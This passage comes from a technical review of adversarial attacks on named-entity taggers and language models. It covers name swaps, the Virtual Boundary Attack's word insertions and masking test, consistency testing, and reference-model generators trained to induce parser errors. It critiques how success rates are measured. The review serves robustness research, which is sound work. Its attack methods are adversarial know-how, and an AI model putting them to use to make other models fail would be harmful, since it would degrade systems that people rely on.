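The size of the drop is also puzzling because Walkowiak's scores include context words and each edit replaced only one name, yet accuracy fell by up to 17 points. Even a tagger that mislabelled every word of every new name would lose that much only if those names made up about a sixth of the words. The drop could come from tags becoming misaligned with the words when a name changed length, or from a score that gives names extra weight. WiNER's most common new error was finding only part of a name, which fits misaligned tags but could equally be a real weakness.

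More recent rules for swaps do cover grammar. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in their names. Its instructions require a real name of the same type, the same replacement for every mention, a matching gender where a pronoun refers to the person, and any necessary grammatical change, such as "a" to "an". The result must also be plausible for the type, so a city must replace a city. These rules would prevent "Danish Realm" without its article and probably "Tavildara" for "U.S.". They would not by themselves resolve "Markham rejected the offer", since the new sentence is fluent and Markham is a real city.

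### Tests of large language models

It is unclear how far the 2021 results apply to large language models. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested whether such models recognise names or recall pairs of names and labels from their original training. If they had memorised the pairs, they should have done well on CoNLL-2003 without further training, but they did much worse without it than with it. The study concludes that they don't rely on memorised pairs. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, because a model could still learn to depend on familiar names during further training, which only a test that changes the names or their contexts can detect.

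Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, ran one. They had GPT-4o replace names with ones from regions that training data probably underrepresents, such as "Anna" with "Dongxin", and sometimes replace common nouns with local equivalents too. People then labelled the edited sentences without seeing the original labels, so the scores don't depend on carried-over tags. The measure was

U = (100/N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

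where oᵢ and mᵢ are the model's F1 on sentence i before and after the edit. U was 22 for GPT-5, 22.3 for GPT-4o, 27.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 25.1 for BERT. No other edit affected NER as much.

But U counts improvements as well as failures, and in most cases the models did better on the new names. This is the opposite of RockNER's result. The most likely reasons are that FLUKE didn't choose names for their difficulty and that people corrected the labels. The test used only about 100 sentences, too few to show how much each reason contributed.

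For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose hard names. They collected about 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, and put them into short texts where the name could refer to a person or a thing. Twelve large language models found 20–40% fewer of these names than of common American first names. Newer models generally did better, but even the strongest missed or misclassified up to 20%.

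Pham and colleagues filter names in the opposite way to RockNER. They removed any name that matched a real non-human entity in Wikidata, so "Markham" would not have qualified. Their examples are ambiguous because of the context, as in "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", which is followed by a sentence about a culprit. Adomite is a real surname and no mineral has that name, but an annotator who saw only the text might well guess that it was a mineral. Pham and colleagues are concerned with privacy, where missing a real person's name does harm even if the text is ambiguous. As a measure of tagging errors, however, their result includes cases in which a careful human reader would have made the same mistake.

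## Inserting an entity's boundary word at a distance from entities

Yang and colleagues, who named label shift, also proposed an attack meant to avoid it, the Virtual Boundary Attack (ViBA). It keeps every word of the sentence and adds one more at some distance from any name. They reasoned that such a small edit would not change the names' correct tags. ViBA fooled taggers more often than the older attacks they tried, but a good part of that success comes from a test for which nobody knows the right answer.

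### Stray boundary words

The idea came from two odd behaviours in taggers. In one, a tagger correctly labelled "Paul Fischer" as a person in "His name is Paul Fischer." When Yang and colleagues added a second "Fischer" at the front, giving "Fischer his name is Paul Fischer.", the tagger no longer recognised the full name. The new sentence is clumsy, but any reader can see that Paul Fischer is still a person, so the tagger made a real error.

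The second example is "South it works with South Korea." The tagger labelled the stray "South" as a geopolitical entity (GPE). When Yang and colleagues masked "South Korea", replacing each of its words with the placeholder that BERT-style models use for a hidden word, the tag of the stray "South" changed to O. Apparently the tagger had tagged the stray word as a place only because "South Korea" came later in the sentence.

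They call both effects entity boundary interference, because the added word is the first or last word of a name.

### The algorithm

ViBA works as follows:

1. It runs the tagger on the original sentence and lists the names that the tagger finds. It doesn't use the gold tags.
2. It bars every position inside a name or within w words of one. Yang and colleagues call w the safety distance and set it to 2.
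3. It takes the first and last word of each name and inserts them, one at a time, at each position that remains.
4. It runs the tagger again and compares the new tags with the tagger's original ones, ignoring the inserted word and the w words on either side of it. Any difference counts as a success.
5. If there is no difference, it masks the name that supplied the inserted word and runs the tagger once more. If the inserted word's own tag changes, that also counts as a success.

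The attack stops at the first success and outputs the edited sentence without the mask.

One of the paper's sentences is "Now, Greg has been playing computer games for an hour at home." OntoNotes counts times as entities, so the tagger should find "Greg" and "an hour". If the two words on either side of each entity are barred, a word can be inserted in three places, before "playing", "computer" or the full stop. Inserting "Greg", "an" or "hour" in each place gives nine candidates, such as "Now, Greg has been an playing computer games for an hour at home."

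The number of candidates grows with the number of names times the sentence length, so the attack is fast. It processed about four English OntoNotes sentences per second, while CLARE took around half a minute per sentence.

### Success rates

Yang and colleagues attacked taggers built on four language models of the BERT family. These are the shares of sentences on which ViBA reported a success:

| Victim model | WNUT 2017 (English) | OntoNotes (English) | MSRA (Chinese) | OntoNotes (Chinese) |
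|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.1% | 73.2% | 91.2% | 85.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 67.1% | 70.0% | 91.7% | 86.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 56.1% | 70.7% | – | – |
| MacBERT-large | – | – | 93.2% | 89.4% |

The shares must refer to sentences that contain a name, because only about half of the sentences in each test set contain one. A variant that replaces a context word instead of inserting one usually had a slightly higher success rate.

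With RoBERTa-large on English OntoNotes, ViBA reaches 70.0%, compared with 55.0% for CLARE and 17.1% for RockNER's context edits. On WNUT 2017, the gap between ViBA and RockNER is much smaller, at 67.1% versus 64.3%.

These comparisons are not like for like, because only ViBA has the masking test. For the other two attacks, Yang and colleagues counted a success when the predicted tags changed. They also report how often each of ViBA's tests fires per entity, which makes it possible to estimate how much the masking test adds. On English OntoNotes the figures are:

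| Victim model | Entities that trigger the first test | Entities that trigger the masking test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 22.3% | 55.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 17.1% | 52.6% |
| DeBERTa-large | 14.5% | 51.0% |

Sentences with names have 2.45 entities on average in this dataset. With RoBERTa-large, the first test could therefore succeed on at most about 42% of these sentences (0.171 × 2.45), even if each entity that triggers it were in a different sentence. So at least 28 of the 70 points come from the masking test alone, and without it ViBA would score below CLARE. However, the first test is stricter than the rule applied to CLARE, because it excludes tags close to the edit, where label shift is most likely. The results therefore don't show which attack finds more real errors.

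The success rate also depends on how many insertions the attack can try. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower English rates to shorter sentences with fewer names. If the tagger finds no names in a sentence, ViBA has nothing to insert and the attack fails, so a tagger that never found a name would count as perfectly robust by this measure. This may lower the success rates on WNUT 2017, where taggers miss many names.

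### Do taggers rely on boundary words?

Lin and colleagues had concluded that taggers memorise patterns in names. To find out which words of a name matter most to the tagger, Yang and colleagues masked them one at a time and measured how far the tagger's probability for the name's type fell. On English OntoNotes, it fell by an average of 48 points when they masked a boundary word and 26 points when they masked an inner word. On MSRA, the drops were 18 and 3.5 points.

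Some of this difference would appear even in an ideal tagger. Only names of three or more words have inner words. If the boundary figures include shorter names, they include cases like "Greg", where masking the boundary word removes the whole name. In longer names, the inner words are often the least informative, such as "of" in "The Republic of China". A last word like "University" or "Airlines" indicates the type, so a tagger should use it.

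The experiment also doesn't show that inserting a boundary word elsewhere in the sentence does more harm than inserting any other word, because the paper doesn't compare its success rate with those of inner words and random words inserted at the same positions.

A further experiment examined the vectors that BERT-base produces for each word before the final layer chooses a tag. In successful attacks on English OntoNotes, the inserted word's vectors before and after masking the original name had a cosine similarity of 0.95. Yang and colleagues infer that the language model is fairly stable and that the final layer switches too easily from one tag to another. But a cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, and without the same figure for failed attacks it is hard to say whether that is a small change.

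### What the safety distance does

The claim about label shift became weaker between the two versions of the paper. In the 2023 preprint, Yang and colleagues wrote that ViBA "perfectly avoids" the problem. The 2024 version has "maximumly avoids", and it concedes that a slight label shift issue remains when w is 1. It adds that w = 2 largely mitigates this, and it reports how the success rate changes with w (RoBERTa-large, English OntoNotes):

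| Safety distance w | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.6% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 55.6% |

The rate would fall as w grows even if no insertion ever changed a correct tag, so the fall alone does not show that label shift is disappearing. One reason is that a larger w leaves fewer places to insert the word. A two-word name bars 2 + 2w positions. With 2.45 such names in a sentence of 24 words, that is about 10 positions when w is 1, 15 when w is 2 and 20 when w is 3. When w is 4, it is the whole sentence, and the attack has room only if barred areas overlap or run past the end of the sentence. A larger w also lowers the rate by widening the stretch of tags that the first test ignores.

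The table does help Yang and colleagues' case in another way. Even with the four words on either side of an entity off limits, the attack succeeds on more than half of the sentences, so an inserted word joining up with the name beside it is rarely the cause of those successes.

Yang and colleagues recruited people to rate fluency, but neither version reports annotators' assessments of the edited sentences' tags, so the choice of w = 2 is based on judgement.

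A fixed distance can't ensure that the correct tags stay the same, although the 2024 paper still states that the safety areas "guarantee that the original entity tags will not be changed". In the sentence "Ministry of Defence staff briefed the new minister of health of Peru", an attack with w = 2 may insert "Ministry" before the second "of", producing "the new minister Ministry of health of Peru". An annotator could well read the last five words as one organisation, which would change the correct tag for "Peru" from B-GPE to I-ORG. "Peru" is four words from the insertion, so the first test would compare its tag and count the change as a success. Such cases are probably rare. The variant that replaces words can also delete the word that made a name's type clear.

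The safety areas also surround only the names the tagger found. If the tagger missed a name, the attack may insert a word right next to that name or inside it. The first test is mostly unaffected, since it ignores the tags nearby, but the correct tags of the sentence may still have changed.

### Consistency tests without gold tags

ViBA's first test compares two sets of predictions without using the correct tags, so it also counts a success when an edit changes the tagger's answer from wrong to right.

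This approach is defensible if the correct tags outside the ignored window are the same before and after the edit. Two different answers there can't both be right, so the tagger has made at least one mistake, even if nobody knows which answer is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it where checking outputs one by one would take too much work.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems*, built a testing tool for NER on the same principle. The tool, called TIN, edits sentences in three ways:

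- It replaces one verb, adjective or noun phrase with a similar one, such as "emergency care" with "medical care", and leaves the names that the tagger found alone.
- It turns a statement into a question.
- It shuffles names of the same type within a sentence, so that "Spotify, Apple Music, and Deezer" becomes "Apple Music, Spotify, and Deezer".

After a replacement, TIN checks only the names that appear in both sentences. In one example, the edit changed "independent" to "American", which is a name under some guidelines. TIN did not check the new word, but it detected that the tagger had switched "BBC News Russian" from organisation to miscellaneous. To reduce changes of entity type, TIN compares the replaced word with its replacement in context and discards the edit if their similarity is below 0.65.

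Yu and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged pairs by hand, which Yang and colleagues did not do. They ran TIN on BBC news sentences, which had no gold tags, with two open-source taggers and the commercial services of Microsoft and Amazon. Of 784 flagged pairs, 702 (90%) contained a real error in at least one of the two sentences, and the other 82 were false alarms. Shuffling names produced the most false alarms, up to 22% of flagged pairs.

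Yu and colleagues applied the same check to SeqAttack's versions of BERT-Attack and CLARE on CoNLL-2003. Only 12 of 50 reported successes for BERT-Attack and 14 of 50 for CLARE contained an error in either sentence, compared with 171 of 178 for TIN. If that is right, roughly three quarters of the successes of BERT-Attack and CLARE were false. The samples of 50 are small, with a sampling error of about 12 points either way, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. However, Yu and colleagues judged their own tool and its rivals themselves.

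About half of the individual predictions in flagged pairs were wrong (1,877 of 3,828), as one would expect if the tagger usually gets one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong. An inconsistency is therefore good evidence of an error in the pair, but weaker evidence that the edited sentence is a valid adversarial example. For ViBA, the error should more often be in the edited sentence, because the original is ordinary text like the tagger's training data. Checking a hundred of ViBA's successes by hand would show how often the error is there.

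Consistency tests also have a blind spot. If the tagger makes the same mistake on both sentences, nothing looks wrong.

### The masking test

The defence from consistency works only if the correct answer stays the same, and it is unclear whether the masking test has a correct answer at all. Annotation guidelines cover how to tag "South Korea", but not a stray "South" in front of "it works with South Korea".

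Yang and colleagues regard this independence from labels as a strength. They argue that the inserted word has no connection to the original name, so hiding that name shouldn't affect the inserted word's tag, whatever that tag is. This is persuasive for "South", since a person who didn't think the stray word was a place wouldn't change their mind because a country appeared five words later.

It is less persuasive when the name tells the reader what the stray word refers to. Suppose the attack turns "The award went to Denzel Washington." into "Washington the award went to Denzel Washington." A reader would take the first "Washington" to be the actor. If "Denzel Washington" were hidden, the same reader would probably guess the city. A tagger that then changed its tag for the first "Washington" from person to place would match the reader's interpretation, but ViBA would count it as fooled.

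The masked sentence is also unlike those a tagger normally labels. The placeholder appears in language models' pretraining but not in ordinary NER training sentences, so some of the tags may have changed because of the placeholder itself. One could check this by masking ordinary words elsewhere in the sentence and counting how often the inserted word's tag changes.

Finally, the test counts a change in either direction. If the tagger labels "South" as O in the edited sentence and as a place only after the mask goes in, ViBA still outputs the edited sentence as a successful attack, even though the tagger's output for that sentence may be entirely correct.

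### Broken grammar

A word inserted into the middle of a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical. Yang and colleagues respond that ViBA's sentences are at least more fluent than the alternatives and stay close to the originals. ChatGPT gave ViBA's English OntoNotes sentences an average fluency of 66.6 out of 100, compared with 54.1 for CLARE and 54.7 for RockNER. The average similarity to the original sentence is about 98 out of 100.

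The fluency scores would be more useful with a score for the unedited sentences. The similarity figure is close to what the earlier toy model predicts for any repeated word. In that model, inserting a second copy of one word into a 24-word sentence gives a similarity of 25/√(24 × 27), or 0.98, to the original, wherever the copy goes.

Their better answer is that the error on "Paul Fischer" still counts despite the bad grammar. People can find names in clumsy text, and real text is sometimes just as clumsy, as when a program copies a web page and runs a heading into the first sentence. This answer works for the first test but not for the masking test, where the question is how to tag the misplaced word itself.

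### Retraining on ViBA's sentences

Yang and colleagues also retrained BERT-base on a mixture of original and attacked sentences, tagging each inserted word O and keeping all the other tags. The table compares this with ordinary training and two other defences. FreeLB alters word vectors during training and leaves the sentences unchanged. Boundary masking hides the first and last words of names at random (here with a probability of 50%), so the tagger has to use other clues.

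| Training | English: attack succeeds | English: F1 | Chinese: attack succeeds | Chinese: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 89.2 | 85.5% | 85.0 |
| With attacked sentences | 68.6% | 75.4 | 77.7% | 84.1 |
| FreeLB | 70.5% | 89.5 | 86.0% | 85.2 |
| Boundary masking | 67.7% | 88.3 | 85.4% | 83.6 |

Retraining on attacked sentences lowered F1 on unedited OntoNotes test sentences by 0.9 points for the Chinese tagger and 13.8 points for the English one. It reduced the attack's success rate on the English tagger by less than five points. Yang and colleagues write that retraining doesn't damage F1 substantially, especially in Chinese, but this is true only of the Chinese tagger.

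Wrong tags are one possible cause. The attack's first test ignores the tags around the insertion because the inserted word may be an entity or form one with its neighbours. In retraining, however, the inserted word is always tagged O. This is nearly always wrong for a one-word name, because the boundary word is the whole name. In "Now, Greg has been Greg playing computer games", the training data would tag the first "Greg" as a person and the second as O. A tagger trained on many such sentences might start to miss names in ordinary text.

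The difference between the languages fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues note as a limitation that a Chinese boundary token is typically a single character, while an English one is a meaningful word. A single character inserted away from any entity is rarely a name, so the O tag is more often correct in Chinese than in English.

Other causes are just as possible. The English tagger may have suffered from training on so much ungrammatical text, or one training run may have gone badly. The paper doesn't report how many attacked sentences went into the mixture, and it gives F1 without precision and recall. If wrong O tags caused the drop, recall should have fallen much more than precision. A cleaner check would be to retrain on the same sentences but leave the inserted words out of the loss. A recovery in F1 would then show that the tags caused the drop.

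Boundary masking avoids the issue because it adds no words. It lowered the attack's success rate in English slightly further, but also reduced F1 by 0.9 points. It had almost no effect on the attack in Chinese. Against another attack, RockNER, it raised BERT-base's F1 from 65.3 to 68.7.

### Large language models

Yang and colleagues left out generative models such as ChatGPT on the grounds that BERT-style models were still the best at NER, which was a reasonable choice in 2023. No one appears to have published a test of ViBA on a large language model since then, so it is unclear whether a stray "Fischer" would cause errors in a current one.

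Later studies have tried other edits on such models. Jin and colleagues attacked NER models built on large language models, including instruction-tuned versions. *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction* (2025) uses language models to make 14 kinds of edits to data for NER and two related tasks. People checked the accuracy of the models' annotations.

The test closest to ViBA is in FLUKE, where Otmakhova and colleagues added one word or phrase expressing an attitude to each sentence, as in "She coldly turns her down". The NER score changed by an average of 5.5 points per sentence for BERT, 3.2 for GPT-4o, 7.1 for GPT-5 and 14.0 for DeepSeek R1. These insertions are fluent and don't repeat part of a name, so they should be easier for models to handle than ViBA's.

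The inserted words probably don't explain DeepSeek R1's high figure. Its score changed by 13.0 points on average across all 17 kinds of edits, including quite trivial ones. Models that reason at length before answering can give different answers to the same question, and a measure that counts every change will include these differences.

Pham and colleagues found a related inconsistency with names that resemble places, companies or minerals. They put each name into five short texts of similar structure, and most of the models they examined in detail gave different answers across the texts for at least 10% of these names. For common first names, every model was consistent at least about 95% of the time. However, the texts are deliberately ambiguous, and 204 volunteers recognised the ambiguous names as human only two thirds of the time, so a changed answer isn't always a mistake.

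Anyone who runs ViBA on a large language model will face the same instability. Both of its tests count any change in the output as a success. If rerunning a model on the same text changes a tag in 5% of sentences, an attack that tries 40 insertions per sentence could appear to succeed on 87% of sentences even if the inserted words have no effect (1 − 0.95⁴⁰, if the changes are independent). The attack would need a control in which the model tags the unedited sentence as many times as it tags edited versions.

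## Working out the correct tags of the changed sentence

The methods described so far all try to make edits that keep the correct tags unchanged. An attack can instead let the tags change and then find the new ones. It can then rewrite a whole sentence or change an entity from a place to a company, but it needs a source for the new tags, and that source can also make mistakes.

### Two reference models in place of gold tags

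Wenjuan Han and colleagues took this approach in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020). They attacked part-of-speech taggers and dependency parsers, which identify the word that each word in a sentence depends on. After an edit like the one that produced "I fire a writer", the attacker no longer knows the right answer, so they estimated it using two other models of the same task, called reference models. If the two reference models give the same answer and the victim model gives a different one, the victim is probably wrong.

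Their score for an edited sentence x′ is

s(x′) = −f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C),

where A is the victim's output and B and C are the outputs of the two references. The paper describes f as measuring the difference between two outputs and adds that a higher score means a better adversarial example. Both statements can't be true, because the score would then fall as the victim moved away from the references. The signs work only if f measures agreement, so this is probably a slip in the wording.

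In the earlier example "But stocks went falling.", the victim tagged "But" as a proper noun (NNP) instead of a conjunction (CC). Let f be the share of the five tokens that get the same tag from both models, and suppose that the models can disagree only about "But":

| Who disagrees about "But" | f(A, B) | f(A, C) | f(B, C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only the victim | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 |
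| Only reference B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| All three differ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The score rises most when only the victim disagrees, and doesn't rise when only one reference disagrees. If f measured difference, the second row would score −0.4 and the first row 0, so the attack would avoid the sentences it is meant to find. The last row shows a weakness, since the score rises by half the usual amount for a word that has no agreed tag.

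A neural network generates the edited sentences. It first learns to restore sentences with missing words. Reinforcement learning then trains it to increase the score described above, the sentence's fluency, and its similarity in meaning to the original. Once trained, the network can generate sentences without querying the victim model.

### What human annotators found

Han and colleagues counted a sentence as a success if the victim model made at least one mistake in it. They compared their generator with a simpler attack that replaces words one at a time, and asked volunteers to annotate 50 sentences.

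| Task | Sentences | Wrong by B | Wrong by C | Wrong by B and C together | Wrong by human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Unedited | 34.2% | 35.3% | 40.7% | – |
| Parsing | Word replacement | 37.0% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 64% |
| Parsing | Generator | 87.4% | 86.5% | 89.0% | 72% |
| Part-of-speech | Unedited | 30.6% | 35.5% | 45.7% | – |
| Part-of-speech | Word replacement | 55.6% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 16% |
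| Part-of-speech | Generator | 78.1% | 73.3% | 89.0% | 52% |

The unedited sentences already score 40.7% in parsing and 45.7% in part-of-speech tagging. A long sentence offers many chances for a mistake, so much of the 89% would remain without any attack.

Error rates per word show more clearly what the attack adds. On ordinary test sentences, the parser gets 4.6% of words wrong by the gold standard. On the generated sentences, the annotators found errors in 18.3% of words. For the part-of-speech tagger, the rate rose from about 2.5% to 8.1%. The generator therefore causes real errors, at three to four times the usual rate, although its sentences are also less fluent than ordinary text.

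For word replacement in parsing, the references' combined figure is close to the annotators'. The other three gaps are too large to be sampling error, which for 50 sentences is at most about 14 points either way. The worst case is word replacement in part-of-speech tagging, where the attack succeeded on 71.6% of sentences according to the references but 16% according to the annotators. The annotators found errors in only 1.8% of the words, no more than the tagger makes on ordinary text, so by their judgement the attack had no effect.

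Even the human figures may be too high. The volunteers had a background in linguistics and trained on the Penn Treebank, but they could see the references' outputs while they worked, which probably biased their answers towards the references.

The column for both references together also conflicts with the paper's statement that sentences on which the references disagree are discarded. On the unedited part-of-speech sentences, the victim differs from B on 30.6% and from C on 35.5%, a total of 66.1%. Each sentence on which the references disagree adds at least one mismatch to this total, because the victim can match at most one of them. Each sentence on which they agree and the victim differs adds two. If the victim were wrong on 45.7% of the agreed sentences, the total would be at least 91%.

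So the column can't be a consensus unless the three columns cover different sentences. Its figures are all consistent with a count of sentences on which the victim differs from at least one reference, which would treat many of the references' own disagreements as errors by the victim. The columns for single references are safer to use, and they still exceed the human figures for the generator by about 15 points in parsing and 21 to 26 in part-of-speech tagging.

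### Mistakes that the references share

Agreement between two references is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. If each were independently wrong on 3% of words, both would be wrong on fewer than one word in a thousand. But models trained on the same treebank tend to learn the same errors.

The attack can't detect errors that the victim shares with reference B, and the published figures give a minimum for this overlap. The victim parser gets 4.6% of words wrong on unedited text but differs from B on 3.2%. If both figures cover the same words, B must make the same mistake as the victim on at least 1.4% of words, or about 30% of the victim's errors. For part-of-speech tagging, the same calculation gives at least 22%.

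Mistakes that the references share and the victim avoids are more harmful, because they make an attack look successful when the victim is right. Suppose the victim alone is wrong on 1% of words, and both references make the same mistake on another 0.5%. A third of the victim's apparent errors are then false, and reinforcement learning steers the generator towards sentences with more of these false errors. The proportion of false errors rises as the victim gets better, which may be why the gap is wider in part-of-speech tagging, where the victim dates from 2016 and the references from 2003 and 2011.

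Han and colleagues recommend references that are accurate and differ both from each other and from the victim. They tested this in parsing by varying the references and having people annotate the results:

| References | Words wrong | Sentences wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the victim | 11.4% | 64% |
| Same design as each other, but not the victim | 13.6% | 62% |
| Three different designs | 18.3% | 72% |

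The differences between sentence rates are within sampling error, but the rates per word support the advice.

They also retrained the parser on 2,000 generated sentences, using the references' parses as the correct answers and dropping any sentence on which the references disagreed. Accuracy on ordinary text rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. The part-of-speech tagger, retrained on 1,000 sentences, rose from 97.55% to 97.68%. These gains are tiny, but the estimated tags did no visible harm. The evidence that retraining protects against the attack is much weaker. The human success rate in parsing fell from 72% to 70%, which is one sentence in 50. The paper gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ for this drop, which is not credible for so small a difference.

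### Changing a name's type on purpose

When an edit follows a known rule, the same rule can supply the new tags. Chen and colleagues treat the change of "Wilson" from a company to a person as an accident to avoid. Reich, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Expert Guided Adversarial Augmentation For Improving Generalization in Named Entity Recognition*, make such changes deliberately and update the tags to match.

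They wrote lists of words and phrases that turn one type of name into another, and applied them to the CoNLL-2003 test set:

| New type | Change to the name | Added context, for example | Sentences in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Add one of 44 words or phrases, such as "University", to a one-word name | "and its team" | 510 |
| Person | Add one of 152 surnames to a one-word name | "and her team" | 391 |
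| Location | Delete one of 82 words or phrases, such as "Bank of", from an organisation's name | "'s football club" | 99 |

In one example, an edit changes "graduate in Brazil" to "graduate from Brazil University", so the correct tag for "Brazil" changes from B-LOC to B-ORG, and "University" is tagged I-ORG. In another, "Munich Re" becomes "Munich's largest corporation", so "Munich" now refers to the city instead of being part of a company's name.

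The added context matters because changing the name alone may not determine its type. If the rule deletes "United" from "Manchester United", "Manchester" could still refer to the club in a sports report. In "Manchester's football club", it clearly refers to the city.

The rules often produce bad sentences, so two graduate students with backgrounds in linguistics checked the results, made small corrections and kept 1,000 good ones. In a trial on 50 sentences, they agreed 78% of the time on whether a sentence's quality was high or low. They didn't tag the sentences from scratch, so this figure doesn't measure tag accuracy.

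A BERT tagger's F1 was 90.8 on the original test set and 71.8 on the new one. The new test set has its own tags, so a tagger loses points if it still labels "Brazil" as a place in "Brazil University". Few other tests can detect such errors, which the original tags would hide.

Some of the 19-point drop may come from odd sentences instead. In "Colts Zardari and her team won", for example, the name of an American football team, the Colts, becomes a first name. A tagger could fail on this because it can't use context or because Colts isn't a usual first name. Adding the same phrases to names without changing the names' type would help to separate these two causes.

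Reich and colleagues then applied the rules to the training data and retrained the tagger. They left a quarter of the phrases out of training so that the test contained some new ones, then repeated the experiment with all the phrases included. Mixup, in the last row, blends the model's internal vectors for an original sentence and its edited version, and blends their tags in the same proportion.

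| Training data | F1, original test | F1, changed types | F1, changed types, all phrases in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences only | 90.8 | 71.8 | – |
| With edited sentences | 90.5 | 87.7 | 93.0 |
| With edited sentences and mixup | 90.5 | 90.2 | 92.3 |

The rules assigned the tags in the edited training sentences, and nobody checked these sentences by hand. F1 on the original test set hardly changed, so the tags were probably mostly right.

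The difference between 87.7 and 93.0 suggests that the tagger partly learned the phrase lists, as Reich and colleagues acknowledge. Even 87.7 is probably too high, because three quarters of the phrases still appear in both training and test. A better test would use phrases written by someone else.

### Choosing the tags before the words

A third method sets the tags first and then finds words to fit them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MELM*, use it to produce extra training data for languages with few tagged sentences. They face the same problem as attackers and call it token-label misalignment.

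A simple way to create new names is to mask the old ones and let a language model fill the gaps. The model uses only the context, so it may produce words of the wrong type. For example, it could replace "European Union" with "Washington has", which fits the sentence but isn't an organisation.

MELM prevents this by writing the tags into the sentence:

1. It puts the tag before and after every word in a name, as in "B-ORG EU B-ORG rejects B-MISC German B-MISC call".
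2. It masks 70% of the words in names, chosen at random, and trains a language model to restore them. The model learns to use the tags as well as the context.
3. To generate new sentences, it masks about half of the words in each name and fills each gap with a random choice from the model's five most likely words. It does this three times per sentence.
4. It removes the tags from the text and keeps them as the labels of the new sentence.
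5. A tagger trained on the original sentences labels the new ones, and MELM keeps only those on which it agrees with the intended tags.

The table shows the F1 of taggers trained on the results, averaged over English, German, Spanish and Dutch:

| Original sentences | No extra data | Same-type swaps | Plain masking | MELM without tags in the text | MELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7 | 50.9 | 55.0 | 64.2 | 70.4 |
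| 200 | 66.5 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| 400 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| 800 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

With 100 sentences, MELM beats plain masking by 15 points. About nine of these points come from training the model to restore names, and six from putting the tags in the text. With 800 sentences, the advantage is about one point.

Zhou and colleagues print the five most likely words for each of five masked names. Only one of plain masking's 25 suggestions has the right CoNLL-2003 type. The trained model gets nine right without tags in the text, and the full method, which includes the tags, gets about 21. The examples are hand-picked, but they illustrate how much the tags help.

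They also show that a replacement can still change the correct tag. In "Clinton aide resigns, NBC says", the model's first choice to replace "Clinton" is "French". "French" is a surname, so it could take the person tag, but anyone who read "French aide resigns" would take it as a nationality, which CoNLL-2003 tags as MISC.

The filter in the last step should catch many such cases, but it also discards every sentence that fools the tagger, so the method is unsuitable for an attack as it stands. An attack based on MELM would have to filter with a separate tagger and then test the victim on the remaining sentences. The references' shared mistakes would matter here too.

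### Large language models as writers and taggers

An older alternative to MELM trains a language model to write tagged sentences from scratch. With 100 original sentences, it raised F1 only to 60.5, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its ungrammatical output. Large language models write fluently, but their tags may still be wrong.

In *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, Kamath and Vajjala (2025) showed language models ten tagged sentences at a time, in 11 languages, and asked for 20 new ones. On average, 97% of GPT-4's sentences were usable, meaning only that a program could read their format, compared with 59% for a small Llama model and 12% for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model.

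They judged quality by training taggers on the sentences. As few as 100 human-tagged sentences could give better results than much larger numbers of model-written ones. Adding the model-written sentences sometimes worsened taggers that had already learned from a related language. Either wrong tags or unnatural sentences could explain this, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

In *LentEx* (2026), a language model wrote texts together with their entity labels in 100 domains, and people judged 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 2,000 examples to be correct. When the model wrote all the texts first and labelled them afterwards, the figure was 91%. The paper cites this as support for writing text and labels together, but the half-point difference is within sampling error. The labels are also for latent entities, which a text can imply without naming, so the model didn't have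 to mark exact spans.

Tagging exact spans in existing text is harder, and the results vary widely. Merdjanovska and colleagues had two open models from 2025 tag four datasets and compared the tags with the gold ones:

| Dataset | F1 of the models' tags |
|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 61–71 |
| CoNLL-2003 (a subset) | 75–85 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 70–74 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73–80 |

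Each range covers three combinations of model and prompt. On the CoNLL-2003 subset, all three used the same model, so the prompt alone made a difference of ten points. The prompt also changed the kind of mistake. With one prompt, half of the errors were names given the wrong type, while with another, the most common error was tagging something that wasn't a name.

*Universal NER v2* (2026) found the same tendency to tag too much. In one English dataset, human annotators marked 682 names and GPT marked 1,262, apparently including generic references to organisations. Across 19 datasets, the best of three models reached an average F1 of 0.497 against a human annotator, compared with 0.741 between human annotators.

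Much of the gap probably comes from the dataset's annotation guidelines rather than the models' ability. A model may correctly identify what a phrase refers to but not whether a particular dataset counts it as a name. If so, examples from the dataset should help, and they do. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) put up to 500 tagged sentences in the prompt. When they chose the sentences most similar to the one being tagged, performance levelled off at around 100 sentences, and the language models then matched or beat a BERT tagger trained on the full dataset in nearly all cases.

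On five specialised domains with 100 examples each, this approach averaged an F1 of 79.4. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model tag 2,000 new sentences per domain and recheck the half it was least confident about, with separate prompts for invented names, missed names and wrong types. A BERT tagger trained on the resulting data scored over five points higher than the language model did when tagging directly.

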